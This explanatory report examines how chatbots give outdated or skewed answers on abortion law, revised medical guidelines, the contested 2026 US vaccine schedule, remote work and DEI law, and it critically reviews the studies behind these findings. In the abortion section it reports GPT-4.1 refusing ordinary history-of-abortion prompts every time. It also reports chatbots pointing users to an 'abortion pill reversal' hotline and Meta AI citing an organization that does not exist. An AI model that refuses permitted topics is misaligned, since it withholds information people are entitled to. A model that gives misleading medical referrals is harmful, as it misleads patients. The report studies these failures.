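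Abortion-rights groups have tested chatbots informally. If/When/How, which ran tests with I Need An A and the Digital Defense Fund, reported that when Gemini described how to get an abortion in a state with a ban, it left out pills from shield-state providers. Amy Merrill of Plan C, which provides information about abortion pills, said in Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026) that some AI tools interpret "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that no abortion is available in any form. Ling and colleagues describe a call from a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT had told that abortion was completely unavailable in her state. The state had a six-week limit, which people often call a "six-week ban", so a similar confusion may explain the error.

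Answers can also change without a new model. Mashable found that ChatGPT briefly became vague in early December about getting abortion pills by mail in Texas, calling the matter "risky" and "unsettled". HB7, a new Texas law against mailing the pills, was in the news at the time. ChatGPT may have given more weight to coverage of that law, OpenAI's safeguards may have caused the change, or it may have been chance. If the law was the reason, some of the vagueness was a reasonable response to it.

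Groups that publish legal information are now rewriting it to account for how chatbots use it. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, told Salon that it considers how AI tools will summarize updates to its map of state laws. Rebecca Nall, the founder of I Need An A, said chatbots' answers have improved since her group and others changed their wording, but she gave no figures.

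### Errors that are not outdated law

Many of the reported problems concern medicine or referrals, and newer legal information would not fix them. Salon mentions a 2024 study of ChatGPT's advice on self-managed abortion, in which people take abortion pills without a clinician's involvement. Two researchers put 65 questions to the GPT-3.5 version and analyzed about 11,000 words of replies. The replies were mostly correct about the drugs and their common side effects, and they described abortion pills as safe under a clinician's care. But they described self-managed use as dangerous and as raising the risk of complications.

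The researchers considered this false. They cite evidence that the pills are about 96% effective without supervision, with serious problems in fewer than 1% of cases. The World Health Organization had accepted the practice by 2015 and published a protocol for it in 2020, both before the model's training data ended in 2021, so the cutoff can't explain the error. ChatGPT generally advises people to see a doctor, which may explain it better, and some of the replies the researchers criticized did little more than recommend medical supervision. The safety of mifepristone remains politically disputed in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration expects to finish a new review in March 2027, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *Reproductive Health Digest* (2026).

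Chatbots also refer people to "abortion pill reversal", taking the hormone progesterone after mifepristone, the first of the two abortion drugs, to try to continue the pregnancy. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says science does not support the treatment. Supporters cite a 2018 report on 754 patients in which 48% of the pregnancies continued, but the study had no comparison group, and some research suggests that close to half of pregnancies may continue after mifepristone alone.

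Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025) tested five free tools in August 2025: ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. The watchdog group, which is critical of abortion pill reversal, asked each tool whether a person can reverse an abortion pill's effects and whether she can change her mind after taking mifepristone. Seven of the ten answers gave the number of a hotline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organization, and only two gave any other number. Meta AI attributed the hotline to a "National Association of Abortion Reversal", which doesn't exist. Only one answer mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone.

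Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate, and the first question used the promoters' own term, "reverse". But a real user might ask either question, and all five tools gave the hotline at least once. Campaign for Accountability suspects this happened because more text promotes the treatment than opposes it. More than 500 crisis pregnancy centers, which encourage women to continue their pregnancies and do not provide abortions, promote it on their websites, while only a few medical bodies have published pages against it. If so, the mechanism is the same one that can preserve an old rule in a model's answers, except that here the more common text isn't outdated.

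Other tests found links to the same centers:

- Google's AI summaries cited the centers' pages when describing ultrasound requirements in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, according to The Star's *Google's AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* (2025).
- ChatGPT recommended one to a person asking how to get an abortion in Texas, as If/When/How reports.
- Two of the three sources in a Google summary about changing one's mind after mifepristone were such centers, according to Amnesty International UK, which supports abortion rights.

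The problem seems to have continued into 2026. In July, Warnes (2026) announced an investigation by the news site openDemocracy that found AI agents "nudging pregnant women to anti-abortion sources". *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia*, an abortion-rights newsletter, quotes the investigation's explanation that medical institutions have less reason to write pages for AI tools to find.

Refusing to answer is a separate problem from presenting old law as current. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt based on the page "History of abortion" all 100 times and a prompt about anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, but never refused a control prompt about skilled workers. The paper concludes that such refusals probably became more common during the study, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy.

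### Criticism from abortion opponents

Abortion opponents object to chatbots for nearly the opposite reasons. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published advice that ChatGPT gave to a user who said they were a young girl seeking an abortion without her parents' knowledge. ChatGPT suggested having the pills sent to a trusted adult and opening the package when nobody was home. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, says Charley, a chatbot for people seeking abortions, is irresponsible to tell users in states with bans that they can still get pills, which the group considers illegal there. Oregon Right to Life's *AI Chatbot Directs Kids to Planned Parenthood* criticizes a chatbot character, "Good Rudi," for referring children to the abortion provider.

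These complaints are mostly about whether a chatbot should give such information, especially to minors, and they don't show that it had the law wrong. No answer about pills by mail will satisfy everyone, because abortion-rights groups count leaving them out as an error and Live Action objects to including them. A grader can avoid taking sides by checking separately whether an answer correctly describes the state's ban, other states' shield laws and the unresolved conflict between them.

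## What happens to medical advice when the guidelines are revised?

On March 29, 2024, the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. Within a week, researchers in Germany had asked GPT-4 about five invented patients for whom the old and new guidelines make different recommendations. Seven physicians then judged the answers, and in 51% of their judgments, the advice agreed with the new guideline. When the researchers attached the new guideline to the same questions, the figure rose to 91%.

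Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested the model so soon after the revision because its training data almost certainly did not contain the new text. This makes a wrong answer easier to explain than in the Paxlovid and ciprofloxacin cases, where a chatbot could have given the same reply for reasons other than outdated training data.

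### One patient under two guidelines

Many people with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver, never need drugs, so guidelines set thresholds for starting treatment. The two most important blood tests measure the virus's DNA, in international units per milliliter (IU/mL), and ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells.

One of the five patients was a 36-year-old man with 3,000 IU/mL of viral DNA and an ALT level above normal. Under the 2015 guideline, a patient like him needed more than 20,000 IU/mL to qualify for treatment, unless he had cirrhosis (severe liver scarring). The 2024 guideline lowered the threshold to 2,000 IU/mL for patients with raised ALT. A doctor would have monitored him under the 2015 guideline but offered him antiviral drugs under the 2024 one.

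The question put to GPT-4 asked whether the man should be treated according to the WHO's guideline, without giving a year. The 2015 edition was the only one the model could have learned, and nothing in the question indicated that a newer one existed. The other four cases worked in the same way:

| Patient | 2015 guideline | 2024 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 36, with 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT | treat above 20,000 IU/mL | treat above 2,000 IU/mL |
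| Girl, 14, with significant scarring but no cirrhosis | treat adults with cirrhosis | treat adolescents and adults with significant scarring |
| Pregnant woman in an area without the relevant virus tests | no recommendation | consider the drug tenofovir to protect the baby |
| Man, 46, with osteoporosis and poor kidney function | entecavir, or a lower dose of tenofovir | entecavir, or a newer form of tenofovir |
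| Woman, 52, with no laboratory DNA test available | rapid tests need more research | rapid tests are an acceptable alternative |

### What the 51% and the 91% measure

The percentages are less precise than they look. Seven physicians each judged five answers, for a total of 35 judgments, so 51% is 18 judgments and 91% is 32. GPT-4 also gave only one answer per case in each condition, and a second attempt might have produced different ones.

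GPT-4's score of 51% without the document is also surprisingly high, because the researchers built every case so that the two guidelines differ, and they report that GPT-4 mostly followed the old one. They don't print its answers, but the cases suggest some explanations. For the man with poor kidney function, entecavir is correct under both guidelines, so a physician could reasonably have accepted an answer based on the old one. The model could also have learned the newer rule from another medical body. European liver specialists, for example, had used the 2,000 IU/mL threshold for years before the WHO adopted it.

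The physicians also disagreed about whether an answer matched the new guideline. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the 51% is a poor estimate of how many of GPT-4's answers were up to date.

The improvement is better established than the starting point. The physicians also rated how clear each answer was, whether it used the details of the case and whether it contained errors. On a combined score, all five cases improved when GPT-4 had the guideline. If the document made no difference and each score was as likely to fall as to rise, the probability of five improvements would be

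(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

With the guideline attached, every physician gave the answer about the 36-year-old man full marks on every measure. The answers about the pregnant woman scored lowest with and without the guideline. The new guideline says only that doctors "may" consider tenofovir for her, and such qualified advice may be harder to reproduce than a numerical threshold.

Part of the improvement could have other causes. The researchers always asked the question first without the guideline and then again with it in the same conversation, so GPT-4 had a second try as well as a new document. The rating for clear wording also rose from 1.86 to 2.86 out of 3, and physicians may have marked some of the first answers as disagreeing with the guideline because the wording was vague. Asking the question twice without a document, or attaching the 2015 guideline instead, would have helped separate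 these effects.

Siepmann and colleagues also made the task easier than an ordinary search by giving GPT-4 the complete, correct guideline and no competing documents. They acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit, since a doctor's search could return both editions, or guidelines from several organizations.

### 512 questions whose answers changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) describes a much larger test, which covers changes in medical evidence across many fields. The test used reviews from Cochrane, an organization that collects all the relevant studies on a medical question and publishes a conclusion. Medical bodies often rely on these reviews when they write guidelines, but the reviews report what the evidence shows and do not tell doctors what to do.

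Researchers gathered 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them. In 2011, for instance, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may help, though the benefit may be small and the drugs promote resistant bacteria.

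GPT-4o mini turned each review's aim into a question and sorted the review's conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two people, one of them a physician, checked and corrected the verdicts for all 512 questions. The researchers asked eight language models to choose a verdict for each question without looking anything up.

They graded the same answers twice, first against the most recent outdated verdict and then against the latest one. A model whose answers reflect outdated medical knowledge should score higher in the first grading. The table shows both scores and the share of answers that matched the outdated verdict.

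| Model | Score against outdated verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
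| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones, though for Mistral the difference was negligible. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the latest verdicts. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models had memorized outdated medical knowledge. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because a model that knew no medicine could have produced many of the same results.

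### How much of this could be guessing?

A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time. On 512 questions, its share of outdated answers would usually fall between 29% and 37%. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 were slightly below a third, and Qwen, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral were within or right at the edge of the range. Only Mistral, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were clearly above it. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share, with about 37 more outdated answers than random guessing would give.

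Even those three results have another possible explanation. Of the outdated verdicts, 237 are "not enough information", compared with 160 of the latest ones. A model that always gave this verdict would match the outdated answer in 46% of cases, more than any model in the table, without having memorized any of the reviews.

The two scores have the same weakness. They are F1 scores, which combine two measures for each verdict. Precision is the share of a model's "supported" answers, say, that are correct. Recall is the share of the questions whose correct verdict is "supported" that the model identified. The F1 score is

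F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the table gives the average for the three verdicts, multiplied by 100.

A model that always answers "not enough information" would score 5.2 points higher against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones, a larger gap in that direction than any in the table. Against the outdated verdicts, its precision for that answer is 237/512, or 46%, and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.63. Its F1 is zero for the verdicts it never gives, so its average is 21.1 out of 100. The same calculation against the latest verdicts gives 15.9. A model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher against the latest verdicts, so it would appear to have kept up with research.

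Average recall is a fairer measure here. A model that ignores the question will average about 33.3% recall across the three verdicts, whichever verdict it gives most often. The eight models averaged 37.6% against the outdated verdicts and 35.1% against the latest ones. The difference suggests that their answers lean slightly toward older medicine, but the main result is that the models did poorly, scoring only a little above chance on either set of verdicts.

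*Facts Fade Fast* also reports evidence that this problem doesn't affect. It examined many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for wrong verdicts. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral answered yes and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. The 2023 update had found the evidence too uncertain to guide practice. Because Mistral cited the 2014 review, this is a much more convincing case of outdated knowledge than a matching verdict alone would be.

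Another example from Vladika and colleagues is less convincing, because the answer they call outdated matches neither the original review nor its update. The 2006 review found too little evidence to say whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, and the 2019 update found the drugs beneficial where malaria is common. Llama 3.3 answered that doctors do not recommend them.

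The researchers also found that, on the full set of 16,501 questions, five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. This would be expected if the models had learned older research better, but recent reviews may also have conclusions that are harder to sort into three verdicts.

### Old reviews in the training data

Training cutoffs can't explain most of these errors. The researchers place all the models' cutoffs in 2023, and Cochrane had published the vast majority of the latest verdicts before then. A cutoff could explain the low scores on reviews from 2023 and 2024, but not the decline that began years earlier.

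PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral are a useful check because they were trained further on biomedical papers, including abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical research. PubMed contains every review in the test, so both models had very probably seen the current conclusions as well as the outdated ones. They still matched the outdated verdict about 37% of the time, and scored slightly higher against the outdated verdicts than against the latest.

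The researchers could examine OLMo 2's training data directly because its developers publish it. The name of Cochrane's journal appears 144,493 times in the collection they searched. They also counted how often each review's title appears. The average count falls almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the newest, since other papers and websites have had longer to mention the early ones. This is the same kind of imbalance as in the invented example of 1,000 old passages and 100 new ones.

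But OLMo 2 had the smallest share of outdated answers of all eight models, and it scored higher against the latest verdicts. So the one model whose data have been shown to favor older reviews shows no sign of favoring older conclusions. It may be too weak to have learned much from either the older or the newer reviews. The count is also rough, because an updated Cochrane review often keeps its title, so a mention of the title does not always show which edition a website is citing.

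Users can spot an outdated source more easily if the model names it, because a doctor who reads "a Cochrane review from 2014" can look for an update. GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane in only 2 of its 16,501 answers, while Mistral did so in 783 and BioMistral in 2,067. GPT-4o usually wrote something general, such as that studies have shown a benefit, which gives a doctor no specific source to check.

### Why search helped less than the hepatitis guideline

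The researchers also tried a simple form of search. They entered each of the 512 questions into PubMed and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. This raised the scores of the five models they tested against the latest verdicts:

| Model | Without search | With the first PubMed result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.7 | 39.6 |
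| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.2 | 35.4 |

All five models improved, but none came close to the 91% agreement that GPT-4 reached with the hepatitis guideline. The two figures measure different things. The WHO guideline also contained the answer to every hepatitis question, while the first PubMed result could be a single small trial, a paper on a related subject or an outdated review. Qwen, the smallest of the five, improved the most and ended with the highest score, which suggests that the abstract mattered more than what the models remembered.

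In the newer test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 favored current recommendations much more clearly than any of these eight models. The two tests used different questions, though, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

### The US childhood vaccine schedule

Both studies graded models against a single authority. Grading becomes much harder when authorities disagree and a court suspends a change, as happened with the US childhood vaccine schedule.

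On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for every child from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. A month earlier, the president had asked the health department to compare American recommendations with those of similar countries.

AzPHA's *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, from a state public health association critical of the change, reports that the CDC moved the vaccines against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and hepatitis B, among others, to "shared clinical decision-making" rather than withdrawing them. In this category, parents and doctors decide case by case. Insurance and the federal program that supplies free vaccines still covered them. A chatbot that told a parent in February 2026 that the CDC advised against the hepatitis B vaccine would have been wrong, even if it had up-to-date information about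 the cut.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American pediatricians, rejected the change. It and other medical groups were already suing over earlier vaccine decisions by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and they asked the court to block this one too. On March 16, Judge Brian Murphy put the January decision on hold. His order also suspended 13 of Kennedy's 15 appointments to the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, along with votes from three of its meetings, according to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). The Arizona Public Health Association notes that the judge based the ruling on how Kennedy had made the decisions, not on their scientific merit.

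The administration has continued to press for a shorter schedule. On May 29, President Trump signed an order directing the CDC to align with an assessment that called for fewer childhood vaccines. A second order, on August 10, called for spreading children's shots over more visits and for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines. Swenson and Binkley (2026) point out in *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* that these separate vaccines are not available in the United States. Later that month, the health department asked the public how it should categorize vaccines, according to Mogensen in *Trump administration quietly signals possible changes coming to childhood vaccine schedule*.

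The January cut was still on hold on October 6, when a federal appeals court in Boston heard the government's appeal. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government had appealed only the part of the order about the committee's members. If the government wins, Kennedy could again appoint a working committee, which could recommend further changes.

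| Period | CDC schedule in effect |
|---|---|
| Until January 5, 2026 | the earlier schedule, with 17 vaccines for every child |
| January 5 to March 16, 2026 | the shorter schedule, with 11 |
| From March 16 to at least October 6, 2026 | the earlier schedule, because a judge put the cut on hold |

### What a chatbot is likely to say about the schedule

None of the studies above records what chatbots said about the 2026 schedule. The chatbots' training dates only suggest what they would say from memory.

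Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, so it could have learned only the earlier schedule. Its answer would have been outdated for the ten weeks when the shorter schedule applied, but has been broadly correct again since March. As with North Dakota's abortion ban, a model can be right because its training data predates both the change and its reversal.

Models with newer data could do worse. If a model's data ended in February 2026, it would include the cut but not the court order, so the model could present the shorter schedule as current. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to the end of April and could include about six weeks of writing about the order. Claude Fable 5.2's data runs to June and could cover the order more fully. Without search, neither model could account for the August order or the October hearing.

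Searching can also lead a model to a wrong answer. News reports about the August order are more recent than those about Judge Murphy's ruling, so a model that relies on the newest page could wrongly answer that the CDC now tells parents to space out their children's shots. The order only called for new recommendations. Such changes normally need the approval of the CDC's director, though Swenson and Binkley quote a law professor who thinks the president may be able to overrule the director. A model therefore has to check whether a page describes a proposal or a rule, as well as how recent the page is.

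### What "current" means when authorities disagree

An answer about the vaccine schedule can match one authority's current advice and contradict another's. In February 2026, "every child should get the flu vaccine" contradicted the CDC's advice but matched the AAP's. A grader who accepted only the CDC's schedule would have called the answer outdated, although the AAP had never changed its recommendation. The hepatitis study avoided this problem by naming the WHO in every question.

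A parent who asks "Which vaccines does my daughter need?" may want medical advice or may want to know what her daughter's school requires. States set the school rules, and a change in the CDC's schedule does not automatically change them. The August order only advised states to consider updating their laws. The correct answer about school entry therefore depends on the state, and it may have stayed the same throughout the dispute.

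Many of the people who give this advice also no longer treat the CDC as the default authority. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the agency for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own guidance. A chatbot that searches for vaccine advice can now find several up-to-date pages that contradict one another. The best it can do is name the organization behind each recommendation and mention that the organizations disagree.

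"The CDC recommends 11 vaccines for every child" was correct in February but outdated by April, because the reversal had restored an older schedule. As with court rulings, a grader needs the date of the answer, because the latest edition of the schedule is not always the one in effect. The judge's order was also preliminary, so an answer that said the cut had been permanently abolished would overstate the ruling.

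The answers to some questions do not depend on any authority's current position. Kennedy directed the CDC to abandon its statement that vaccines do not cause autism, but he offered no new evidence, and decades of studies have found no link. A model that repeats the older statement is correct about vaccines but outdated about the CDC's position. It should report the change if a parent asks what the CDC says, and still answer no if the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism.

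## Do models know the newer rules on hybrid work, affirmative action and diversity programs?

An employee may ask a chatbot whether they can work from home on Fridays, and a company may ask whether it can keep a mentoring program for Black engineers. The employee's answer depends mostly on the employer, while the company's depends mostly on the law, which has changed several times since 2023.

The clearest recorded error came in 2023, when GPT-4 drafted a court opinion on university admissions that relied on a precedent the Supreme Court had just abandoned. Surveys suggest that the overall level of hybrid work has changed little since 2022, so a model with slightly old data should still be roughly right about it.

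### How common working from home is

Americans worked about 7% of their paid days at home in 2019 and 26% in 2025, according to SQ Magazine's *Remote Work Statistics*. The share had jumped to around 60% in the spring of 2020, when offices closed. These figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) extends the survey's results to August 2026. FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026), which republishes the monthly results, lists 27.3% for December 2025, 24.5% for January and 26.9% for March. These monthly figures are not seasonally adjusted and show no clear trend.

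The average has stayed near a quarter even though some large employers have called staff back. Amazon told its office workers to come in five days a week from January 2025, and in the same month President Trump ordered federal agencies to end remote work, with exceptions. A model trained on a lot of news about these orders could easily give the impression that working from home was disappearing.

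The claim that "most people work hybrid now" fits American employees who could do their jobs remotely, but not US workers overall. SQ Magazine cites a Gallup finding that 52% of employees in the first group work hybrid and 27% are fully remote. In a July 2025 Owl Labs survey of US workers, 28% were hybrid, 9% were fully remote and 63% were in the office full time. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that 77% of new job postings in early 2026 were fully on-site.

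*Measuring Work from Home* finds that estimates from different US surveys are much closer when the surveys use the same definition, population and question design. If a chatbot gives a number that looks wrong, the number may therefore come from a different survey rather than an earlier year.

SQ Magazine also mentions a global study that found stable rates of working from home among college-educated employees since 2022. If the same is true in the United States, a model whose training data ends in 2023 has fairly current information about how common remote work is. A model whose data ends in early 2021 has less current information, because much of what it learned about remote work dates from when many offices were closed.

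### One request in three different years

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is it all right to ask my manager if I can work from home two days a week?" The answers below are invented, and each would have been sensible in its year.

| Year | Sensible answer | Problem with giving it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Yes, but present it as a special arrangement. Give a reason and offer a trial period. | At many companies this treats an ordinary request as a big favor. |
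| 2021 | You may not need to ask. Check whether the office has reopened and what the health rules are. | It assumes that people work at home unless told otherwise. |
| 2026 | Yes, but read the company's policy first, because it may already set the days. If it requires full attendance, ask about exceptions. | |

The 2019 answer is more useful today than the 2021 one. Giving a reason and offering a trial period still does no harm, and it is close to the best advice available at a company that has gone back to five days in the office. An employee who followed the 2021 answer and stayed home without asking could break an attendance rule.

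Two days is probably a modest request for someone in a hybrid job. If 9% of workers are fully remote and 28% are hybrid, as in the Owl Labs survey, the hybrid group would have to spend this share of its days at home to bring the national average to 26%:

(26 − 9) / 28 ≈ 61%, or about three days in five.

This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys that may define a day at home differently. *Measuring Work from Home* also reports that people in every major demographic group want more days at home than they get, so a manager has probably heard the request before.

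Smaller customs changed too, and models' knowledge of them is harder to grade. Few offices in 2019 needed a rule about cameras in team meetings, because the team usually met in one room. By 2021, colleagues were arguing about whether everyone had to be on camera all day, and many teams have since chosen their own rules. Handshakes went out of use and came back, though not with everyone. A person with a cold once had to choose between going in and taking sick leave, but can now often work from home, regardless of the pandemic's health rules. Teams in the same company may differ on any of these customs, so even a model with fully current data would need to ask what the user's colleagues do.

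A tester could find out which period a model's advice reflects by asking the question without a year and comparing the reply with those the model gives when the question specifies 2019, 2021 or 2026. A match with the 2021 reply would suggest that the advice is outdated, but a match with the 2019 reply would be ambiguous, because caution towards a manager is also ordinary politeness.

### What the Harvard ruling changed

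Admissions officers have a much firmer rule to follow. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court had allowed a law school to consider race as one factor among many to admit a diverse class. Students for Fair Admissions, a nonprofit formed to challenge such policies, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina on the same day. The law firm Wiggin and Dana explains that the group could rely directly on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause only against North Carolina, because the clause does not bind private institutions. The group sued Harvard under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. According to Oyez, a site about Supreme Court cases, Harvard acknowledged using race as a factor, argued that it was following *Grutter*, and won after a 15-day trial.

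On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against both universities. It found their goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that their admissions programs counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as they judge the applicant as an individual.

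The majority did not formally overrule *Grutter*, although Justice Thomas wrote in a separate opinion that it was overruled for all practical purposes. *Dobbs*, by contrast, named the cases it overruled. A legal tool that looks only for an explicit overruling could treat *Grutter* as still valid. A model that calls *Grutter* "overruled" misstates what the majority wrote, though it is right about the practical effect.

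### GPT-4's two draft opinions

In *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, the law professor Fagan (2025) recorded GPT-4's responses on this subject when its training data still ended in September 2021, 21 months before the ruling. Fagan first told the model that it was a judge on the Third Circuit Court of Appeals. GPT-4 replied that it wasn't a judge but could help with legal questions.

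Fagan then described a case in which a university selects students with an algorithm that explicitly includes race, and a student sues for racial discrimination. The lower court rules for the university, and the student appeals. Fagan asked for an opinion deciding the appeal.

GPT-4's draft cited Title VI and *Grutter* and treated diversity in education as a compelling interest, one important enough to justify considering race. It then applied the narrow tailoring test, which requires that the use of race go no further than necessary. According to the draft, the university had not shown how much weight the algorithm gave to race, and there might be a hidden quota. The draft reversed the decision and sent the case back to the lower court.

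A court applying the Harvard ruling would very probably also have ruled for the student, so the draft reached a plausible result through outdated law. A model could similarly apply *Casey* and correctly approve a 24-hour abortion waiting period. But the reasoning matters in practice to the university. Under the draft, it could return with better records of how the algorithm uses race and perhaps win, whereas under the Harvard ruling its safest course would be to remove race from the algorithm.

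The draft also counts against Fagan's more general argument that models tend to state legal rules correctly, even when they invent case names, because they learn the rules from many consistent examples. It cited a real case accurately, but the rule it gave was out of date. Consistent examples help a model only while the rule stays the same. Fagan acknowledges something similar in a footnote, which suggests that ChatGPT would have disagreed with Galileo because of the volume of opposing text.

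In a second attempt, Fagan turned on plug-ins, including one that could read web pages, and told GPT-4 to use recent Supreme Court opinions, specifically including *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. GPT-4 agreed but warned that it might lack information on developments after September 2021. Fagan doesn't print the resulting draft but reports that it referred to the Harvard case and still allowed the university to use race.

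According to Fagan, GPT-4 had learned of the ruling from the web but could not apply it properly because the ruling had played no part in its training. But GPT-4 may never have read the ruling. The case was well known before September 2021. The docket page for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2021) records Harvard's win in an appeals court in November 2020 and a petition to the Supreme Court in February 2021. GPT-4 could have recognized the name, recalled that Harvard had won and written its opinion accordingly.

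Knowing which pages the plug-in returned would help decide between these explanations. Pasting the ruling into the prompt would have been a clearer test, and the model might well have used it correctly, since GPT-4's advice on hepatitis B mostly matched the new guideline once researchers attached it. Fagan concludes that a model will very likely misuse a ruling that was not part of its training, but one conversation with one model is weak evidence for that.

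Fagan expected the next version of ChatGPT to state the law correctly, provided its training data included the ruling and commentary on it. The models on sale at the end of 2026 have been trained on about three years of such text. They can therefore probably answer a direct question about race in admissions correctly, and errors are now more likely on newer and less settled rules about diversity programs.

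### Who has to follow the rules on diversity programs

No single rule decides whether a diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) program is legal in the United States, so a chatbot needs information about who is asking before it can answer.

| Who is asking | Main federal rules | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A university | The Harvard ruling on admissions, and the conditions attached to federal money | How far the ruling reaches beyond admissions |
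| A federal contractor or grant recipient | Anti-discrimination law, plus terms that presidential orders add to contracts and grants | Whether particular cancellations and demands are lawful |
| Another private employer | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment | How much voluntary affirmative action Title VII still allows |

State law can also matter, so a correct answer about a public university in Mississippi could be wrong for one in California. In October 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had blocked parts of Mississippi's ban on DEI in public education, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). California, by contrast, requires continuing education courses for doctors to discuss unconscious bias.

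### Contractors and grant recipients

President Trump signed two executive orders on DEI in his first two days back in office. Order 14151, signed on January 20, 2025, directed federal agencies to close their own DEI offices and to end "equity-related" grants and contracts as far as the law allowed. Order 14173, signed the next day, required agencies to add two terms to every contract and grant. The recipient must agree that obeying anti-discrimination law is material to the government's decision to pay, and must certify that it runs no DEI programs that violate that law. The first term matters because a knowingly false statement about something material can bring penalties under the False Claims Act.

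Order 14173 also ended federal contractors' duty to practice affirmative action by race and sex. They had this duty under an order that President Johnson signed in 1965, as Siler-Nixon explains in *Elimination of Federal Contractor Racially Discriminatory DEI Practices*. Until January 2025, a chatbot that told a contractor to keep up its affirmative action program for women and minorities was describing a legal requirement. That advice is now outdated.

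A third order, of March 26, 2026, went further. *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start adding a contract clause that bars contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order defines these as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, promotion, choice of suppliers and access to mentoring or training. If a company breaks the clause, the government can cancel its contract and bar it from future ones. Contractors must also report suspected violations by their subcontractors.

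The mentoring program for Black engineers would clearly be at risk under this clause if it excluded other employees. The definition covers only race and ethnicity, so it would not include a program open to women of any race, though Title VII could still apply to that program. A model that summarized the order as a ban on DEI would leave out the definition and the fact that it doesn't cover programs based on sex.

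The city of Baltimore and two academic associations persuaded a district judge to block three provisions of the January 2025 orders, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended that injunction and then vacated it on February 6, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The court based its decision on the fact that the plaintiffs had challenged the provisions as written and not any particular use of them. It reasoned that the certification covers only programs that violate existing law, and that nobody has a constitutional right to run such a program. If officials misread anti-discrimination law or cancel a grant unlawfully, the recipient can sue over that decision.

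In one such case, brought by researchers at the University of California, lower courts found that the administration had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling millions of dollars of their grants. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The decision left the lower courts' rulings in place while the lawsuit continues, but it did not settle whether the orders are constitutional.

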